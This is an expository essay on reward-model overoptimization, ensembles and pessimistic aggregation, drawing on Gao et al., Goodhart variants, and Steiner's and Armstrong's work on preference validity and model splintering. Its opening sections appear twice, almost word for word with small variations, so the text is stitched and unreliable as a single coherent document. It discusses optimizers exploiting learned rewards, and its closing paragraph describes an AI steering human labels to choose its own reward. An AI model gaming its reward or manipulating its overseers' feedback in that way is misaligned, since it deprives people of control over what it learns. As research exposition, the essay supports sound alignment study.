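# Domains of validity for learned preferences, and pessimistic aggregation of model ensembles

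## Reward models, ensembles and overoptimization

A reward model is a machine-learning model, trained on human choices or ratings, that gives an output a score meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers of language models either sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model to produce answers that score well. Both methods optimize against a reward model trained on a limited set of examples. A hard enough search for high scores tends to find outputs unlike those examples, whose scores may no longer reflect what people want. One proposed remedy is to train several reward models, treat the situations where they roughly agree as the learned preference's domain of validity (where one can rely on it), and combine their scores so that the low ones count for more.

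### From choices to scores

The training data are usually comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$, such as a question, with two answers, and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores, and just as useful for learning.

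To get from choices to scores, most work relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

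Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

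where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and the average runs over the dataset. If the model puts the chosen answer three points ahead, that comparison adds about 0.05 to the sum; if it puts it three points behind, about 3.05. When the reward is just a weighted sum of fixed features, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey for statisticians. Practitioners sometimes patch the formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people go on making slips even when one option is far better than the other.

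The fit does not fully determine the scores. Adding an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because $f(x)$ cancels in the difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such an $f(x)$, and proves that equivalent functions imply the same choice probabilities and the same best policy under the training objective given below. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt need not be better than a 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, and that its raw score should not be read as an absolute utility.

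The free constant is harmless with one model but can mislead when there are several. Two models might rank every answer to a prompt identically yet give scores that differ by five points, and a naive measure of spread would count that gap as disagreement. Scores from different models need a common zero and a common scale before comparison.

### Optimizing against the scores

In this literature, a policy is the system that produces answers, described as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers $y$ to each prompt $x$. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ answers from it, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ means a more extensive search for a high-scoring answer.

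Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy from which training starts, normally a language model already fine-tuned on human-written examples. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers that the new policy gives; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new one favors answers that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution,

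$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores five points above another gains on it by a factor of about 150 relative to the starting odds. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 22,000. An error of five points in the reward model has exactly the same effect as a real advantage of five points. Rafailov and colleagues give the penalty's purpose as keeping the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and preserving variety in the answers.

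Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but experimenters can calculate its divergence from the starting policy with the standard formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This gives about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. They can therefore plot both methods on the same axis.

### Why optimization leaves the training data behind

An input is in-distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Reward models mostly train on pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy, and a held-out test on more such pairs measures only how well they perform on answers from that policy. Optimization then favors answers with very high scores, which are rare among ordinary samples. Some of these answers are excellent, and the reward model overrates others. As selection gets stronger, the selected answers become less like any that people have compared.

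Answer length is the standard example of overoptimization. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. A reward model can fit those comparisons perfectly by rewarding length everywhere, and an optimizer will then lengthen answers well past the point where readers benefit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs helps because the training data then changes along with the policy. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback this way throughout training and report that it kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

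The general phenomenon goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms by which a proxy comes apart from the goal it stands for:

- *Regressional*: selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error by which the proxy overstates the goal.
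- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the relation once observed between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: an intervention by the person doing the optimizing breaks the link that made the proxy informative.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, acts in a way that makes the proxy fail.

Extremal failure concerns domains of validity most directly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between extremal and regressional failure to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

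### The 2022 experiment on overoptimization

Measuring this with human judges is expensive because each stage of optimization requires many new judgments. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against the proxies, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

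The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened and fell. Optimizing past that peak is what the field calls overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves describe the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

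The $\beta$ here is a fitted constant, not the coefficient of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n curve, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ governs the decline. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, and the whole gain is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$. The group chose this form after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and before running the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, so its success there was a prediction. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

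Adding a KL penalty, the standard defense against overoptimization, to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward reached at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Its effect on the gold reward resembled that of early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits a limitation they point out in KL distance as a measure. Some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add little distance. The penalty is the same for equally large changes, whether they move the policy toward familiar outputs or toward outputs where the reward model is wrong.

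They also tried to say which of Goodhart's mechanisms was at work. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. With equal variances half the apparent gain is real. But the fraction is always positive, so noise of this sort could slow the gold reward's rise and never turn it into a fall. Something else must produce the downturn, and Gao and colleagues expect that it is mainly extremal failure, the reward model going wrong outside its training distribution. I would not put it more strongly than they do; the experiment recorded the fall without isolating its cause.

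## Reward models, ensembles and overoptimization

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human choices or ratings to score how much people would like an output. Developers of language models use these scores either to pick the highest-scoring of many sampled answers or to train the system to produce answers that score well. Both methods optimize against a model fitted to a limited set of examples. A hard enough search for high scores tends to find outputs unlike those examples, where the score may no longer match what people want. One proposed remedy is to train several reward models, treat the situations where they roughly agree as the learned preference's domain of validity (where it can be relied on), and give lower scores more weight when combining them.

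### From choices to scores

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons. A person sees a prompt $x$ with two answers to it, and picks the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores, and just as useful for learning.

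To get from choices to scores, most work relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

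Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the loss

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

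where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and the average runs over the dataset. A comparison in which the model puts the chosen answer three points ahead has a loss of about 0.05; if the model puts it three points behind, the loss is about 3.05. When the reward is just a weighted sum of fixed features, the whole exercise is a logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain in their survey for statisticians. Practitioners sometimes patch the formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because people go on making slips even when one option is far better than the other.

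The fit does not determine the scores uniquely. Adding an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because $f(x)$ cancels in the difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by such an $f(x)$. They prove that equivalent functions give the same choice probabilities and the same best policy under the training objective given below. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt need not be better than a 3 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, and that its raw score should not be read as an absolute utility.

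The arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores is harmless when the model is used alone, but it can mislead in an ensemble. Two models might rank every answer to a prompt identically yet differ by five points on each one, and a naive measure of spread would count that gap as disagreement. Scores from different models therefore need a common zero before they are compared.

### Optimizing against the scores

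In this literature, a policy is the system that produces the answers, represented as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible answers to each prompt. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. A larger $n$ searches more intensively for a high score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The usual objective is

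$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy from which training starts, normally a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers that the new policy gives; it is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as the new one favors answers that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution,

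$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that scores five points above another gains on it by a factor of about 150 relative to the starting odds. At $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 22,000. An error of five points in the reward model has exactly the same effect as a real advantage of five points. Rafailov and colleagues give the penalty's purpose as keeping the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and preserving variety in the answers.

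Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but the standard formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ gives its divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Experimenters can use this to plot both methods on the same axis.

### Why optimization leaves the training data behind

An input is in-distribution for a model if it resembles the model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Reward models often train on pairs of answers sampled from the starting policy, and a held-out test on more such pairs measures only how well they judge that policy's answers. Optimization then changes the inputs the reward model has to score by favoring answers with very high scores, which are rare among ordinary samples. Some of these answers are excellent, and others are overrated by the model. As selection gets stronger, the selected answers tend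 to become less like any that people have compared.

Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons. A reward model can fit those comparisons perfectly by always scoring longer answers higher, and an optimizer will then keep lengthening answers well past the point where readers benefit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing this in practice, with optimized policies writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest outputs helps, because the training data then covers what the policy currently produces. Christiano and colleagues did this during training and report that it kept their system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

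The general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for errors that make the proxy overstate the goal. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the person optimizing intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals makes the proxy fail.

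Extremal failure is the kind that most directly concerns domains of validity. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional failure to interpolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply.

### The 2022 experiment on overoptimization

Measuring any of this with human judges is expensive because every stage of optimization needs many new judgments. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimized a language model against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or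 reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

The proxy score went on climbing. The gold score climbed with it at first, then flattened and fell. Optimizing past that peak is what the field calls overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the group found that two simple curves describe the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

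The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n curve, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ governs the decline. The gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$, and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$. The group chose this form after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, before running the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, so its success there was a real prediction. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance.

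Gao and colleagues found that the standard defense against overoptimization, a KL penalty, did not measurably improve the gold reward that reinforcement learning reached at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. Its effect on the gold reward resembled that of stopping early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings, but it fits a limitation they note in KL divergence as a measure. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without raising the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal with little divergence. A KL penalty is also the same for equally large moves toward familiar outputs and toward outputs the reward model gets wrong.

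They also tried to work out which of Goodhart's mechanisms was responsible. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of gold reward. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. But the fraction is always positive, so noise of this sort could slow the gold reward's rise and never turn it into a fall. Something else must produce the downturn, and they expect that it is mainly extremal failure, the reward model going wrong outside its training distribution. This is an interpretation, though a natural one; the experiment recorded the fall without isolating its cause. And because the gold reward is itself a model's output, the set-up leaves out any gap between the labels people give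 and what they actually want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold reward, the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence.

It took longer to learn how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as their theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2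 percent of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the two forms can barely be distinguished in that case. Both grow very slowly, so collecting more data of the same sort is a slow way to raise the peak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 percent. A developer also can't see where the peak is, as the experimenters could, because that requires the gold reward and the developer has only the proxy score, which keeps rising past the peak.

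### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An ordinary reward model gives one number and no indication of how uncertain that number is, a limitation that Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. An ensemble is an attempt to estimate that uncertainty. It consists of several models trained for the same task but with different random seeds (which set the initial weights and the order of the examples), data or architectures. Some versions use less compute by sharing one frozen network and varying only the final scoring part.

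Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble of reward models in 2017. Each member trained on its own sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. They normalized each member's scores and averaged them. They also chose which pairs of clips to show people next by picking those on which the members' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation to uncertainty, and selecting pairs this way made performance worse in some tasks.

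All ensemble members have to fit the training comparisons, which keeps their scores close on similar inputs. Far from the data, the loss doesn't constrain them to agree, and each extrapolates according to the accidents of its own training. Wide disagreement would therefore suggest that an input is unlike the training data. But members can also extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, if they all reward length, they will all score a bloated answer too highly.

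What the spread should pick up is uncertainty from lack of data, often called epistemic, as opposed to noise in the labels. Take two answers that are equally good. People split evenly between them, and no quantity of further comparisons will make the next person's choice predictable. A well-trained ensemble agrees about this: every member predicts 50 percent. Now take two answers of a type absent from the training data, where half the members predict 90 percent for the first answer and half predict 10 percent. The average is again 50 percent, but here more comparisons would settle the matter. If member $i$ predicts probability $p_i$ and the average is $\bar p$, the variance of the choice splits into the two parts exactly:

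$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{noise in the labels}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

In the first case the split is 0.25 and 0, and in the second it is 0.09 and 0.16. A single reward model that predicts 50 percent cannot distinguish the two cases. The separation is less clean in practice, because noisy labels also make the members disagree when there are few comparisons, and because the formula counts only disagreement among the ensemble's members.

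An ensemble gives each answer several scores, which must be combined into a single number to optimize, such as their average, their minimum, or their average minus a multiple of their variance. The last two give an answer a lower score than the average does when the members disagree, so the optimizer is less likely to select it. How well this protects against overoptimization depends on whether disagreement can show where a learned preference stops being reliable, and whether an aggregation rule can keep the optimizer away from those answers.

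## What it means for a preference to be valid only within a domain

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward assigned a score to every possible answer, however strange. A person's preferences may not cover every case. Someone can know exactly which of two dinners she wants but have no settled view on whether a perfect copy of her mind should inherit her house. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts from 2021, Charlie Steiner argues that human preferences in general are valid in some situations and not in others, and that a system that learns them has to account for this.

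### Competent preferences

Nobody can read preferences directly off a brain. An observer has to decide which part of the world counts as the person, which of her habits are mistakes, how to interpret answers that change from day to day, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never encountered. Different decisions produce different preferences, and Steiner sees no privileged way to make those decisions.

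Steiner calls a preference competent when an observer can reliably predict a person's behavior, across a wide range of situations, by treating her as an agent who has it. For example, a preference for two bananas over one is competent if it predicts her choices at different times and after she has heard arguments on both sides. It is incompetent if her answer changes with the wording of the question or the order of the arguments, and if it helps explain nothing else about her, even when she sincerely claims to have it. A competent preference need not ever have been satisfied. Someone who has only ever received one banana can competently prefer two, if that preference explains how she has reacted.

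He suggests a rough measure for a model $M$ of a person:

$$\text{competence}(M) = \text{bits of predictive usefulness} - \text{bits needed to describe } M$$

Suppose a simple model saves 500 bits in predicting a month of choices and takes 100 bits to write down, while a model with a long list of exceptions saves 520 and takes 300. The simple model is better, with a net saving of 400 bits against 220. But a purely physical model of the person might also predict her well and contain no preferences, or only a preference for obeying the laws of physics. Steiner therefore admits only "agent-shaped" models, which have beliefs, desires and human limitations. Including limitations helps avoid mistaking a person's failure to cure cancer for a preference for cancer. He has no definition of "agent-shaped" and lists finding one among the unsolved problems. He also notes that competence measures usefulness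 to a predictor and can be low for something the person cares about deeply.

Competent preferences often conflict, as when someone likes bacon but also wants to stay slim. But sometimes nearly all the useful models of a person give the same account of what they want. For example, trainers once gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought from the pool, and the dolphins began hoarding trash and tearing it into smaller pieces. A model in which the trainers wanted a clean pool predicts their behavior far better than one in which they wanted a pool full of scraps. In this case, we can safely talk as if the trainers had one true preference.

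### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

The usual account of Goodhart's law compares a proxy $U$ with a person's true preferences $V$. Steiner calls this account Absolute Goodhart and calls $V$ the True Values. On this account, a learned preference that differs slightly from $V$ will fail under strong optimization, and nobody can measure the difference because nobody has access to $V$.

His alternative, Relative Goodhart, compares one model of a person with other reasonable models of the same person, especially the ones people find obvious when they reason in words. Failure then means that optimizing one model has produced a situation which that model scores highly and the others do not. The mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish still apply. Extremal failure, for instance, becomes a move into a region where the models' scores diverge. An observer who has several models can compare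 them with each other, but could never compare them with the True Values.

A commenter on the first post objected that this shows only that the right values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The commenter added that assuming True Values exist favors the optimizer. If optimizing a proxy goes wrong even when there is a right answer, it should go worse, or at least no better, when there isn't one. Steiner replied that he was criticizing the habit of assuming a utility function and grading an AI against it. The objection still has some force, because redescribing a failure doesn't make it rarer, though it does provide something to measure.

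A preference's domain of validity depends on which models count as reasonable. Steiner leaves this to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how others should model, extend or reconcile one's own preferences. For example, his liking for dancing belongs to a model that divides his life into activities, and his liking for the taste of sugar belongs to a model of momentary sensations. If a system reconciled the two by keeping him at home eating sugar forever, he would object to how it had weighed them. But a system has to infer meta-preferences, like other preferences, from words and behavior, and its conclusions depend on how it initially models people. Steiner accepts this circularity, but it means two developers with different starting points could arrive at different sets of reasonable models, and so at different domains of validity for the same person.

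### Two readings of a domain of validity

A domain of validity can be a limit stated along with the model. In Steiner's example, Newtonian mechanics comes with a warning that it does not hold above a tenth of the speed of light. Such a limit is easy to use, but somebody has to know it. Physicists can state this one because they can check Newtonian mechanics against relativity, but nobody has a better theory of a person's preferences to check a learned model against.

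On the other reading, a domain depends on agreement among many reasonable models and needs no stated limit. Trust decreases gradually as the models agree less. A single preference can also have a domain in this sense, which an observer can find by collecting many similar models that use variations on that preference and seeing where they disagree.

On Steiner's account, a situation lies outside the domain if the models disagree about what a person wants, even when they predict the same behavior. For example, two models might both predict that a man will look at his phone all evening, one because he enjoys it and the other because he can't stop. Reward models that use the Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this case, because two that predict the same choices everywhere must also agree on the rewards, apart from an arbitrary constant. An ensemble of them therefore captures only part of the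 disagreement Steiner describes.

### The meal example

Suppose someone wants to find you the best possible meal and builds ten models of your taste. In Steiner's example, nine of the models rate an unfamiliar meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times 2 + 1000}{10} = 101.8$$

If all ten models rate a familiar meal 7, its average is below the strange meal's, so an optimizer that goes by the average serves the strange meal. The tenth model's score for the strange meal could have been lower, since any score above 52 would have led to the same choice.

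The problem can also arise without one absurd score. Suppose the ten models rate a thousand unfamiliar meals, and their ratings of each meal scatter independently around 2 with a standard deviation of 20. The averages then have a standard deviation of $20/\sqrt{10} \approx 6.3$, and the highest of the thousand will typically be around 22. The averages for familiar meals stay between 0 and 10 because the models agree on them. Averaging shrinks errors but doesn't remove them, so a search for the highest average picks meals whose errors happen to be large and positive. Those meals are mostly outside the domain, where the ratings spread out. The more meals outside the domain the optimizer can consider, the more likely it is to choose one.

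Steiner proposes giving more weight to the pessimistic answers or penalizing variance. Scoring each meal by its lowest rating gives the strange meal 2 and the familiar one 7. The strange meal's ratings have a variance of about 89,640 and the familiar meal's have none, so with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the variance, the familiar meal wins once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.00106.

But a penalty chosen to reject this one meal would be too weak to reject others. With $\lambda = 0.0011$, a meal that nine models rate 2 and one rates 500 has an average of 51.8 and a penalty of about 24.6, so it scores about 27, well above the familiar meal. $\lambda$ has to be above $1/180$, or about 0.0056, to reject every meal with nine ratings of 2 and one high outlier. Using the lowest rating rejects all of these meals without having to choose a value for $\lambda$.

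The ten models need a common scale, as reward models do. If the tenth model's score of 1,000 were equivalent to a 10 from the others, the meal would still be controversial, but its corrected average would be only 2.8. Steiner lists comparing preferences across models as an open problem.

The tenth model might also be right. With a meal, a person could find out by taking one bite, at little risk. The case for refusing is stronger when the trial is expensive or irreversible, and it then depends on what lies where the models disagree. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of the sequence, Steiner denies that some wonderful world is hidden there and holds that the whole notion of human preferences breaks down. This is a premise of his position, and the meal example does not prove it. He presents the pessimistic rule as a meta-preference that people would endorse, and he concedes that ordinary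 Bayesian averaging would be correct if one of the models were true and we just didn't know which.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong's *Generalised models* approaches the same problem through concepts. People state their goals in terms of the features of some model of the world, such as happiness, honor, or a red cube. Model splintering happens when a change of model makes those features break down. The case that matters for preferences is reward splintering, where a reward defined on the old features can be extended to the new model in several plausible but conflicting ways.

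AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview from 2022, contains a small example. An AI trains on pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on the picture, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Let $s = 1$ if the face smiles and $t = 1$ if the word is "happy", with both 0 otherwise. Since $s = t$ on every training picture, the reward

$$R_a = a\,s + (1-a)\,t$$

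fits the labels perfectly for every $a$ between 0 and 1. Then the AI gains the ability to change the text. For an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it, $R_a = 1-a$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The training labels do not determine which value is right.

An ensemble whose members have different values of $a$ would agree on all the training pictures and disagree on this one. If the AI scores each picture by its lowest reward over all values of $a$, both kinds of mismatched picture get 0, and only a smiling face marked "happy" gets 1. Pessimism thus keeps the AI to pictures like the ones people labeled. Armstrong similarly recommends that an AI become more conservative the more its reward splinters, and that it ask people for guidance where this happens.

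His general definition describes a model by its features $F$, the environments $E$ in which it applies, and a probability distribution $Q$ that links the features. A refined model covers the same environments in more detail or more accurately, and a map $q$ takes its description of a situation back to the old one. A reward $R^*$ on the refined model continues the old reward $R$ if

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

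for every situation $e$ that the old model could describe. The reward splinters if two simple continuations differ substantially elsewhere. Both "simple" and "substantially" are judgment calls, as Armstrong admits. Without the demand for simplicity every reward would splinter at once, because one can always write a continuation that makes an arbitrary exception for a single new object.

Even simple training data can be generalized in many ways. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images of two zeros, one above the other, labeled "zero", and images of two ones labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any one of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on which ones stop occurring together in later data, even if that data is unlabeled. If images with a zero above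 a one start to appear, the classifier has to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. The members of an ensemble will disagree about these images only if some rely on the top digit and others on the bottom.

In a later post Armstrong proposed a way to detect reward splintering. Give each candidate reward $r$ a weight $f(r)$ that is higher for simple rewards that fit the labels. Let $m(r)$ be the highest expected value of $r$ that the AI could reach if it pursued $r$ alone. The measure is

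$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big)$$

which is the loss from having to serve all the candidates with one policy. Take two candidates with weight one half each, one that rewards smiles and one that rewards the word. If the AI can produce a smiling face marked "happy", it satisfies both, and the loss is $1 - 1 = 0$. If it can produce only mismatched pictures, the loss is $1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The variance of an ensemble's scores on one picture is the same in both situations, because it takes no account of what else the AI could do.

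### When more feedback helps and when it doesn't

Armstrong describes two reasons why candidate rewards disagree. Sometimes people have a real preference but have not described it in enough detail. For example, a robot that should put one Lego block on top of another might simply flip the block over. Anyone watching can see that this is wrong, and more labels will correct it. At other times the preference itself is undefined. Armstrong thinks there is currently no answer to whether a being with no continuity of experience and no sense of identity would count as happy. People will have to choose how to extend the concept of happiness, and asking them more often won't reveal an existing answer.

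Steiner's notion of competence suggests a way to tell an under-described preference from an undefined one, which is to reword the question. If people still answer consistently, the preference was probably real but under-described, and if their answers change with the wording, it is probably undefined. If developers collect thousands of comparisons on an undefined question and use the same wording throughout, an ensemble's members will all fit those answers and agree with one another. The extra data removes their disagreement without making the preference any better defined, because a different wording would have produced a different consensus.

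Armstrong's later post describes an extreme version, in which an AI that can predict how people will answer each possible question can choose its own reward by choosing which question to ask. He suggests training it on questions labeled as manipulative or honest, but he expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to steer those labels too, at which point people can no longer teach it anything.

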